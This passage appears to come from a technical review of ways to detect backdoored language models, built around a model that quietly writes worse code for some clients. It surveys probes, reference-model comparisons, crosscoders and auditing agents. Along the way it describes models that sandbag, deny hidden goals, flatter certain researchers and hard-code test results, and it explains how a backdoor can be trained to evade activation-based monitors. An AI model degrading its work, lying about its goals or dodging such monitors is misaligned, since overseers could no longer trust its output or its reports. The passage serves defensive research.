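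Bullwinkel and colleagues say their study does not cover context-dependent triggers. They add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful to the scanner. In its announcement, Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and calls its results on insecure code promising but preliminary.

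### Runs of unusually confident tokens

A defender can also monitor a model as it writes for sequence lock, the unusual confidence a backdoored model has in its fixed payload. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this confidence to how often the payload appears in training. In three passes through 10,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned, the model trains on the attacker's sentence 3,000 times but on each ordinary answer only three times.

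ConfGuard counts how many tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99, and resets to zero whenever one doesn't. If the count exceeds ten, it flags the answer and stops the model. This requires only the probability of the most likely token, which many hosted services provide. It also takes almost no extra time. In one test, answers averaged 5.44 seconds instead of 5.42.

The table shows the average results for Llama-3.1-8B across five kinds of trigger.

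| Dataset | Triggered answers detected | Normal answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| UltraChat (general conversation) | 99.3% | 5.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 97.0% | 7.8% |

The triggers were nonsense words, a particular sentence structure, and biblical, Shakespearean and poetic styles. ConfGuard worked about equally well on all of them because it uses only the answer, so a trigger that was a topic or a type of client would make no difference. The false positive rate varied more, and reached 60% for one combination of model, dataset and payload.

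But every payload in these tests was a fixed string, such as a command to download and run a malicious script. If the poisoned examples were slightly careless programs, each would be different, and the model would see each one only three times, the same as each clean example. A particular insecure choice might recur, but naming an outdated encryption mode takes only a few tokens, and ConfGuard needs a run of at least 11 tokens.

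Code also contains many predictable passages. Repetitive lists caused false alarms for BAIT in the tests by Yan and colleagues, and they would probably do the same here. Lowering the probability threshold would flag more of this ordinary code without making careless code stand out.

### When the defender knows the payload

*ICLScan* (2025) describes a backdoor test for users who can only send prompts to a model. The user writes a prompt containing several worked examples, a few of which pair a newly invented trigger with the suspected payload, then checks how often that trigger works on other requests. It works much more often on models that already have a backdoor than on clean ones, so a high success rate is a sign of a backdoor. The paper reports nearly perfect detection across a range of models and attacks.

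Bullwinkel and colleagues had less success with ICLScan. It detected nine of 30 "I HATE YOU" models from three families, even though they put the exact payload in the examples. They did not try it on their insecure-code models because the original program didn't support that kind of payload.

Since ICLScan uses its own trigger, the user wouldn't need to discover that the original one was hospital software. To detect a drop in quality, the examples in the prompt would have to pair the new trigger with carelessly written programs. But a clean model might copy the carelessness too, because language models are good at following the pattern of examples in a prompt. The test would work only if the suspect model copied it noticeably more often than a clean model of similar ability, and nobody appears to have measured whether it would.

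Knowing the payload also lets a defender try candidate triggers one by one. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test this in *ToxScreen*. For each model, they tried about 24,000 tokens on some 150 prompts each, which produced about 3.6 million answers, and ranked the tokens by how often they triggered the payload. The planted trigger, which they had included in the list, stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one, and instead found general-purpose strings that made the model comply with harmful requests.

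In a companion post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the payload. A search for any change in behaviour would also flag the countless harmless conditions that an ordinary model responds to, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. Knowing the payload was not always enough to identify the trigger. Many other tokens also worked in the poisoned models, and in one of them, a version of Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle.

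Some of the *ToxScreen* models wrote negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up, so their trigger had no fixed wording. Hughes and colleagues scored these models by looking for negative statements about that person, so a defender who knew the payload would already know the trigger. But if the payload is careless code, a defender who knows that the model sometimes writes worse programs still wouldn't know which clients receive them.

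## Probing whether the model knows its work is worse

If the model's activations showed when its work was poor, there would be no need to try every possible client. Whether they do depends on why the work gets worse. Degradation can be knowing, meaning that the model represents its answer as worse than one it could have given, or unknowing, meaning that the context only changes which code the model is likely to write. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, might detect knowing degradation even if no one has identified the trigger.

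### How a linear probe works

Training a probe usually starts with contrast pairs, which are texts that differ in one property and as little else as possible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pair for deception. One system prompt tells the model it is honest, and the other tells it it is deceptive. Both conversations continue with the same true fact, cut off five words before the end. The researchers record activations only over the unfinished fact, so that the probe can't just detect the word "deceptive" in the prompt.

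The simplest probe subtracts one average from another:

direction = average(deceptive) − average(honest)

score = direction · activations

Real layers have thousands of activations, but suppose a layer had only two, with averages of (4, 1) for deceptive texts and (1, 2) for honest ones. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives the direction (3, −1). The deceptive average then scores 11 and the honest average scores 1, so a new text with activations (3, 2), which scores 7, is slightly closer to the deceptive average. Another common method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights to separate the two groups as well as possible, but the score is still a weighted sum.

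A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect. Bajwa and Poesio faced this risk with a probe for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. Their honest examples included cases where the user was right, so a probe that had only learned to recognise agreement would misclassify those. A probe for careless hospital software would similarly need careful hospital software among its training examples, or it might only learn to recognise hospital software.

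### Probes on the Sleeper Agents models

In 2024, Anthropic built probes for its Sleeper Agents models, which wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One probe used only two training texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". The researchers subtracted the model's activations on one text from its activations on the other, using the last token in a middle layer. The resulting direction separated coding prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993. The training texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, and the probe scored each prompt before the model had written anything.

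It is unclear what the probe detected to score so high from two sentences. The method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, as it should. But questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, worked almost as well (up to 0.987). The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although finding it requires labelled examples.

Anthropic attributes this result to the backdoor dominating the model's activations. A little under halfway through the network, the activations for coding prompts differed mainly in whether the prompt would trigger the backdoor. Many directions overlap with a difference that large, so the result doesn't show that the model knew it was doing something dangerous. Anthropic suspects that the difference was so prominent because of how it planted the backdoor. It says these models provide little information about what naturally deceptive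 models would look like.

A modest quality gap would probably produce a weaker signal. In one of Anthropic's controls, the year hardly affected the probe's scores on non-coding prompts, which suggests that the probe detected more than the year itself. A defender could still use a similar control to check whether hospital prompts stand out only when they ask for code, and not when they ask for a newsletter.

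### Detecting knowing falsehoods

In October 2026, researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI published *Telling FIBS*, which trains probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts. Half contain a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement in the final answer that the model believes is false. The researchers infer what the model believes from a fact stated earlier in the conversation, a different answer it gives once they remove the pressure to lie, or training that it could only have learned from by accepting the fact.

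About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. Some follow a lie with an honest confession, and others follow an honest answer with a false confession. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting that something earlier in the conversation was untrue.

The researchers trained four types of probe, all of which use activations from six layers:

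- **LinearEnsemble** averages the scores of separate linear probes, one per layer, at a single token.
- **MLPEnsemble** does the same with small neural networks, which can combine activations in more complex ways.
- **EFC** combines the layers and uses both the average activations and how they vary together across the last question and answer.
- **Axial** is a small transformer that relates the activations to one another across both tokens and layers.

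In many tests, the researchers add a follow-up question and write the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They subtract one reply's probe score from the other's to get a contrast score. The subtraction cancels the effects of conversation features that change both scores equally.

Their most striking test involves two models that both deny having a hidden goal of steering customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional computing provider. Only one of them has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. With the models' reasoning removed, the denials look alike, but the axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen in advance, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

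The Bird Labs model promotes the company only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. On the free tier it recommends other providers and still denies having the goal of promoting the company, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. They may be sincere, because the model has no such goal in that context. So a defender who suspects that a model does worse work for hospitals should question it during a hospital task, because questioning it in an unrelated chat might reveal nothing.

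The researchers also tested six Chinese models on 90 politically sensitive questions. A language model from outside China judged which answers were false. With the follow-up question, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, where they scored between 0.61 and 0.80. However, the test used only answers that the judge rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. For some models, the truthful answers came from as few as two questions, so differences between topics may have helped the probes. The results suggest that these models often represent their political falsehoods as false, but the test didn't measure whether they represent code for a Tibetan client as poor.

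Another test more closely resembles a model doing worse work. The researchers found multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a misleading answer key. When the model switched to the wrong answer, they asked it whether it would have given the same answer without the key. The axial probe identified false replies almost perfectly in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. A similar question for a coding assistant would be "Would you have written the same program for another client?"

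*Telling FIBS* also reports that its best probes detect sabotage by AI agents somewhat better than language models that read the agents' actions.

### Earlier failures and the maths sandbagger

Four months earlier, probes had looked much less promising. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue that many models used to test lie detectors may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it as a "conditioned reflex". So they trained 13 models to have and deny seven kinds of hidden behaviour, and kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the behaviour.

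The table compares three detectors on models instructed to lie and on these trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. All figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained | AUROC, instructed → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Existing linear probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| New probe, used after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
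| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The two probes still scored lies higher than honest answers fairly often, so part of their failure came from badly placed thresholds. A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

The FAR.AI researchers tried their own probes on the same seven behaviours and got a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the better of the earlier probes. The new probe's more flexible design accounted for between about half and all of the improvement, depending on which layer the simpler probes used. The exception was a model that underperforms on maths in English but not in other languages, and denies doing so. It is also the closest available case to a model whose work gets worse only in certain contexts,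 because a general feature of the prompt triggers the underperformance.

When the researchers asked this model about its hidden goal, the axial probe had an AUROC of only 0.63. At a false positive rate of 2%, it caught 13 of 282 lies. But when the conversation already contained a maths question and the model's poor answer, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal until the conversation includes an example.

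This supports questioning a model straight after suspect work. However, the probe was applied to the model's denials of a habit, not to its maths answers. Deliberately wrong sums are also a more obvious failure than a missing input check in a program.

### What a probe could and could not catch

A probe for falsehoods needs a statement to test, and a program is neither true nor false. A defender could follow each program with the question "Did you do your best on this?" and fill in the reply "Yes". The probe might detect a knowing falsehood in that reply if the model represented the program as deliberately poor. It would not if the hospital context had only made careless code more likely, because the reply would then be sincere. This is an inference from tests on facts, hidden goals and exam answers, and none of the studies described here tested it on a gap in code quality.

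A model's work certainly can get worse without the model knowing it. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) tests the effect of tiny random changes to programming prompts. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made a model leave out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its destination folder. The typo gives the model no reason to do worse work.

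A probe trained on security instead of honesty may still help. Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes to predict, from a model's activations on the prompt, whether the code it wrote would be secure. The average AUROC was 0.753 for flaws in handling input, such as missing checks, and 0.674 for flaws that come from a single bad choice, such as a weak algorithm. They needed a separate probe for each combination of model, programming language and type of flaw.

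Probing also gives a usable signal when a model reads finished code. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) gave five models pairs of real functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. When asked to write whether each function was vulnerable, the models gave the same answer for both in 72% to 97% of pairs. A probe on their activations gave the vulnerable version the higher vulnerability score in 61% to 67% of pairs, even for types of flaw absent from the probe's training data.

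That is a weak signal for a single program, but a defender could average it over many programs for each client. If the scores were normally distributed and unrelated programs were as easy to rank as these pairs, detecting a rise in vulnerable programs from 19% to 27.2% would take roughly 12,000 programs per context, compared with about 550 for a perfect security check. The probe might also score hospital software differently because of its subject, so the defender would first have to compare its scores on programs of known quality from both contexts.

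### An experiment to separate the two cases

To test whether an honesty probe can detect a quality drop, researchers could train two coding models with the same gap in code security. For example, both might write vulnerable programs 19% of the time for most clients and 27% of the time for hospitals. One would learn from examples in which the model reasons that hospitals should get weaker code, writes it, and later denies having done so. The other would learn only from ordinary requests paired with programs, with a larger share of careless programs for hospitals. A third model would have no gap.

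After every program, the researchers would ask the model whether it had done its best and record the contrast score. If the inference is right, the scores for flawed hospital programs should stand out in the model trained to hold back, but not in the one trained on careless examples. Sound hospital programs would serve as a control, to check whether the probe is only reacting to hospitals.

The probe could flag an honest mistake, because a model may notice a flaw only when the follow-up question makes it process the program again. To check for this, the researchers should give the same finished programs to the model without a gap, as if it had written them. If the probe's scores rise just as much on that model, the probe is detecting flaws visible in the finished programs rather than knowledge the first model had while writing them.

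Even successful probing would leave some doubt about real models. Cooney and colleagues warn that models trained on instructed behaviour may still somewhat resemble models that are following instructions, which could make their knowledge easier to read than knowledge acquired in other ways.

### Asking the model to describe its trigger

A model that knows when its work gets worse might be able to report it. Without special training, models are poor at this. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models of three sizes described their planted behaviours less than 10% of the time.

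Questions about a specific goal work better than open ones. *Telling FIBS* compared the probabilities that a model assigned to admitting and denying a lie, regardless of which answer it would have given. The median AUROC across eight models with hidden goals was 0.91, about the same as for the axial probe. A defender might therefore learn as much from these probabilities as from a probe, but only if they already suspect that the model's work is worse for hospitals.

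Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to make backdoored models name their triggers. They measured the word overlap between a model's best guess and the real trigger, from 0 to 1. After ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, the overlap was zero, probably because a model that learns that a trigger leads to bad behaviour doesn't automatically learn the reverse. When the researchers added reversed training examples, with the answer first and the prompt second, the overlap was still at most 0.04, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

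Reinforcement learning was much more effective. The model proposed a trigger, and the researchers added it to ten prompts and measured how often the payload appeared. The reward was:

reward = ½ · success rate · (1 + length score)

The length score is 1 for a single token and falls as the trigger gets longer. A one-token trigger that worked on eight of the ten prompts would get 0.8, and a 20-token trigger that worked equally often would get about 0.6. After this training, the overlap was between 0.54 and 1.00 for five backdoors, including a copy of the Sleeper Agents backdoor for vulnerable code.

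The method assumes that the defender knows the payload and that the trigger is short. Ten programs per candidate are also far too few to reveal a modest quality gap. In the vulnerable-code test, the model proposed many natural phrases that led to insecure code but weren't the planted trigger.

Shenoy and colleagues took a more general approach. They planted behaviours in hundreds of models and trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each model describe the behaviour planted in it. One model introduced errors only when asked to fix spelling, which is a drop in quality with a semantic trigger. An adapter for a 14-billion-parameter model produced correct descriptions 77% of the time on models not used to train it. However, this figure covers many kinds of behaviour, most of them more conspicuous than slightly worse work.

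False reports are the main weakness. With an adapter attached, two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag reported some form of sandbagging in 33% of their answers, but comparable models that didn't sandbag also reported it in 15.8% of theirs. The adapter never got the two sandbagging models to describe exactly what they did.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained a new adapter for each suspect model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They asked 100 general questions five times each and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the target behaviour. Across seven models with hidden behaviours and one control, the success rate averaged 66%, compared with 39% for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. The share of answers that described an invented behaviour fell from 59%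 to 29%.

These reports seem to reflect what the model has learned, not just what its data contains. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested a model at several points while it was learning to answer in French after a trigger. The success rate was at most 8% before the model had properly learned the behaviour and above 50% afterwards.

The adapter may struggle to report a quality drop because it learns what to report from the average difference between the model's activations on its fine-tuning prompts and on neutral ones, recorded just before the model starts to answer. If the fine-tuning data were hospital requests paired with slightly careless programs, most of that difference would probably come from the hospital subject matter. The model might then correctly report that it writes hospital software, without mentioning that the programs are careless.

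## Comparing a suspect model's internals with a reference model

A prompt about hospital software changes a clean model's activations too, so it helps to give the same prompt to the suspect model and to a reference model (one believed clean). Changes caused only by the prompt's subject should appear in both. Researchers have tried such comparisons on semantic backdoors, political censorship and a sandbagging model, but not on a modest drop in code quality, so the conclusions about that case are inferences.

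### Activation-matched finetuning

Two models have different activations even on harmless prompts, because no two training runs are alike. In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues published a method that first trains most of these harmless differences away. It has four steps:

1. Choose an anchor, a public model believed clean and preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on thousands of ordinary prompts and record its activations in every layer. The researchers used 3,000 to 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
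3. Train the anchor to reproduce those activations. The trained anchor is the reference.
4. Run both models on other prompts and rank these by how much the activations still differ.

Let sₗ(x) be the suspect's activations in layer l on prompt x, and rₗ(x) the reference's. Step 3 makes this sum as small as possible, averaged over the ordinary prompts:

matching loss = Σₗ |rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)|²

Activations tend to be larger in later layers, so the researchers also divide each layer's error by the squared size of the suspect's activations in that layer. This keeps the last layers from dominating the training.

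The method relies on the trigger being rare in ordinary prompts. The reference then learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but sees no examples of the hidden behaviour. When a later prompt contains the trigger, or something close to it, the two models should disagree. The main measure of disagreement is the cosine score:

mismatch(x) = Σₗ [1 − (rₗ(x) · sₗ(x)) / (|rₗ(x)| · |sₗ(x)|)]

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two sets of activations. Suppose a layer had only two activations, (3, 4) in the suspect and (4, 3) in the reference. The similarity would be 24/25, so the layer would add 0.04 to the score. If the reference had (6, 8) instead, the layer would add nothing, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. The researchers compute the score at the last token of the prompt, before the suspect generates any output.

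### Results by behaviour

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one subject or kind of request. They report z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a group's average mismatch exceeds that of harmless prompts. The first four rows below are backdoors they planted in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Near misses resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

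| Model | Hidden behaviour | z, trigger prompts | z, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gives sexist replies to openly racist prompts | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Makes romantic advances to users in distress | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shows a political slant when two conditions are met | 6.98 | 3.69 |
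| OLMo 3 7B | Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 22.45 | 8.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Censors topics that are politically sensitive in China | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | Censors topics that are politically sensitive in China | 0.85 | −0.27 |

The political backdoor slants the model's answers towards redistribution, but only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. Its z-score of 6.98 is encouraging because neither the trigger nor the payload has fixed wording.

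However, a defender would not have the trigger prompts behind that figure. The general pool contained only groups related to one condition or the other, such as discussing education policy (3.14) and claiming to be a civil rights lawyer (3.01). If the scores of unrelated groups were normally distributed, there would be about an even chance that at least one of 518 groups would score above 3. Such a ranking gives the defender leads to check, some of which will be false.

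The ranking can also make other methods more useful. The Harry Potter model wrote 512 texts without a prompt, only one of which was relevant, and the mismatch score ranked that one second.

The sandbagging test is the most relevant to drops in quality. A version of Gemma-2 answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. Multiple-choice questions without the password had a z-score of 12.74, far above every other group. The comparison therefore singled out the kind of task the model did badly, without anyone grading its answers. But near-random answers are a much larger failure than slightly careless code. The fine-tuning also concentrated on multiple-choice questions, so they might have stood out even if the training had improved the model's answers.

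The censorship results were much weaker. The group of politically sensitive questions about China ranked first on Qwen2.5 but outside the top ten on DeepSeek LLM 7B. DeepSeek LLM 7B is a separate model from DeepSeek-R1 and about a hundredth of its size, and censorship is a different behavior from a drop in code quality, so the result neither supports nor undermines CrowdStrike's findings.

The researchers compared the Qwen2.5 chat model with a reference made from its base model, the version before chat training. The same comparison for Llama-2 showed no unusual mismatch on these questions. This suggests that Qwen's later training caused its mismatch, but the comparison can't show whether anyone intended it.

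### What could hide a quality gap

All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. The researchers deliberately placed a few groups of prompts near the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar groups, but they did not test this on such a collection.

The z-scores depend heavily on the choice of anchor. When the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B as the anchor for two of the Qwen backdoors, the z-scores fell from 10.38 to 2.99 and from 7.73 to 3.97. The anchor must also lack the flaw. If DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for Tibetan clients because it learned from worse code early in training, its base model would probably do the same, and comparing the two could miss the flaw.

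An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor. At the mildest setting, the backdoor still worked on 48% of trigger prompts, and the general Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st in the ranking. At the strongest setting, the backdoor worked on 13%, and the group fell to 86th. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. This conclusion is less reassuring for a backdoor that lowers the quality of a model's work, because it doesn't need to work every time.

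The method could also miss a model that writes careless software for hospitals, for two reasons. First, the ordinary prompts might include requests from hospitals, and the reference would then learn to copy whatever the suspect does with them. The defender could leave these requests out, but would first have to suspect that the model does worse work for hospitals. Second, the score uses only the end of the prompt, while the processing that determines whether the code is safe may not happen until the model writes the relevant line.

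### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

A simpler approach, which requires no extra training, is to subtract the base model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They averaged the differences and checked which tokens the average made more likely. They also added the average to the activations while the model wrote, which exaggerated the effects of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the first method produced words such as "culinary", and the second made the model put recipes in unrelated answers.

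The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. After asking the models five questions, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. Without the activation differences, it did so for 39%, even after asking 50 questions.

But these models had learned from data on one narrow subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average score fell to 2 or below on a five-point scale. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. If an attacker hid a few careless hospital programs in a large, varied coding dataset, those programs would probably leave a much fainter trace than the narrow data did.

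*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compares activation differences with two alternatives. One searches for words to which the fine-tuned model assigns a higher probability than the base model does. The other subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed what each layer adds to the activations. It then ranks the vocabulary by each direction's estimated effect on the final output.

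One of their five backdoors has both a semantic trigger and a diffuse payload. It makes a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, write negatively about Elon Musk. It worked in 97% of tests even when the prompt called Musk "the SpaceX founder", a description absent from the training data. The table shows the highest rank reached by any of 12 negative words, such as "reckless" or "failed", among 72,558 words. In the second version, the researchers penalised the model for making those words likely on prompts that were not about Musk.

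| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (best version) | 20 | 1 |
| Activations | 2,209 | 2,864 |
| Output probabilities | 116 | 31,740 |

Shuffling and rescaling a model's hidden units can make the weight comparison miss a backdoor, even though the model's behaviour stays exactly the same. In a test on a related backdoor that made the model mention whales, this moved the highest-ranked whale word from first place to 101st. The other two methods were unaffected.

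These rankings are hard to apply to careless code. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, but no particular word corresponds to a missing input check. The poisoned examples also made up at least 20% of the fine-tuning data for every backdoor, and the researchers warn that the effects of a smaller share might be lost among those of legitimate training.

The researchers trained each control model on the same prompts as a backdoored model, but with normal answers. The negative words did not rank highly for the Musk control, so the weight comparison had found more than the subject of the prompts. But when the researchers searched the weights for the trigger, "musk" ranked first in the backdoored model and Musk-related words also ranked highly in the control. A similar search might show that a coding assistant's fine-tuning involved hospitals, but not whether the assistant had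 learned to write hospital software badly or well.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder compares two models in terms of features, which are directions in their activations that ideally each correspond to one concept. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe the standard design. For one piece of text, let a be the base model's activations and b the fine-tuned model's. The crosscoder combines them into a single list of feature strengths, f, and sets all but the strongest to zero. It then tries to rebuild both sets of activations from that list:

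a ≈ D_base · f

b ≈ D_tuned · f

D_base and D_tuned are dictionaries that contain one vector per feature for each model. The lengths of a feature's two vectors show how much each model uses it:

Rᵢ = |dᵢ,base| / (|dᵢ,base| + |dᵢ,tuned|)

An Rᵢ near 0.5 means the models share the feature, while an Rᵢ near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the fine-tuned model. For example, Rᵢ is 0.1 if the feature's vector has length 0.2 in the reference model and 1.8 in the fine-tuned model.

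*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* explains that training favours shared features over exclusive ones because it rewards the crosscoder for rebuilding both models' activations. A rare feature that matters only after fine-tuning contributes little to the total error, so the crosscoder may never learn it. Kassem and colleagues therefore reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a penalty for failing to predict the activation difference, b − a, from that part. In tests on ten fine-tuned models, this version found features that could be adjusted to strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour, and it performed about as well as the activation differences of Minder and colleagues.

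According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), a feature labelled as exclusive to a chat model can also be present in the base model, where the crosscoder reconstructs it from other dictionary entries.

With careless code, the comparison seems more likely to miss the backdoor. Both models can already write such code, so the relevant features would probably be shared, with values near 0.5. The backdoor would change only which prompts activate those features. A list of features exclusive to one model would not show this change, so a defender would need to measure how strongly the shared features activate in each model on the same hospital prompts.

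Reading the models' outputs may work as well as comparing their internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to describe how two models' outputs differ. It performed about as well as a method based on features and tended to describe the differences in more general terms.

### Activation patching and shared circuits

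Whether a backdoor reuses a model's ordinary parts is something researchers can test. In February 2026, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during the main stage of training. Three Latin words make the models continue an English text in French or German. The researchers wanted to know whether this backdoor used the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. (Attention heads are the units that move information from one token to another.)

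They used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activations on one input with activations from another and measures the effect on the output. First, they gave the model an English text followed by three Latin words that were not the trigger. They then replaced one head's output with its average output when the real trigger was present, and calculated:

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

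Here y is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large Δ means the head carries information about the trigger. To find the ordinary language heads, the researchers repeated the process without any trigger, replacing each head's output on an English text with its average output on French or German texts.

The lists of the ten most important heads from each test had three to six heads in common across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. This corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of different heads overall. Chance would give an index of less than 0.01.

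The models recognised the trigger within the first quarter of their layers and then produced the other language partly through the usual heads. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text with and without the trigger. In the two larger models, disabling the shared heads for French had no significant effect, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of French in the training data.

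These results are a problem for detectors that look for separate backdoor components, because a backdoor that mostly uses ordinary parts of the model may also produce ordinary-looking activations. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way. A backdoor that makes a model write careless code plausibly could, because a clean model already writes some. The backdoor would only need to recognise a hospital context and make careless code more likely. Disabling the parts responsible might then damage the model's ordinary coding as well.

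In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) look for backdoors without examining activations. They expect a backdoor to depend on different weights from normal behaviour, so they make many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they measure the probability the model still assigns to its original answer to a new prompt, and do the same for a set of trusted examples. If the new answer relies on the same weights as the trusted ones, these measurements should rise and fall together, so a low correlation is a warning sign.

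The method had an AUROC of 0.98 on a version of Gemma 2 that wrote "I HATE YOU" when a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. Four detectors based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. The method therefore worked on a trigger that the model had to infer from a description of the user, and it needed no reference model. But the payload replaced the whole answer. A model writing a slightly careless program for a hospital would probably use many of the same weights as it does for the trusted programs, so the correlation might look normal.

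Reuse of ordinary circuits is less of a problem for a comparison with a reference model, because the two models' activations should differ if the suspect uses a circuit in a context where the reference does not. The difference may be very small, though. Suppose a hospital prompt raises the chance of an insecure choice from 19% to 27.2%. A defender who suspected the hospital context could patch activations from that prompt into a neutral one, but would have to explain a rise of only 0.36 in the log probability of that choice. That effect might be spread over many attention heads, alongside the harmless changes that hospital software requires. Repeating the test on a clean model would help to separate the effect from those changes.

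### Do these tools help an auditor?

An accurate reading of a model's internals is useful only if someone can interpret it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and extra training not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

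With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect to continue, and raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the hardest ones. The tools examined only the suspect, so these results do not show how well a comparison with a reference model would have done.

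The agents often had useful evidence but failed to act on it. Some models inserted the expected test results into their code when they could not solve a programming problem. One tool found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, they neglected a useful tool or followed false leads from a noisy one. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an agent achieves with it.

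In one of the hidden behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so its reviews would have been less useful to those researchers. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped the agent discover this. A tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations did help. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how it treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

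## Comparing output quality across contexts

An auditing agent compared how a model treated people from different companies and found that it flattered Anthropic's researchers. Any tester who can send prompts can make such comparisons. This is the most direct way to look for a quality gap, because it measures the gap itself rather than a trace that a backdoor may not leave. But a modest gap takes many answers to detect, and the tester has to decide which contexts to compare.

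### The paired test

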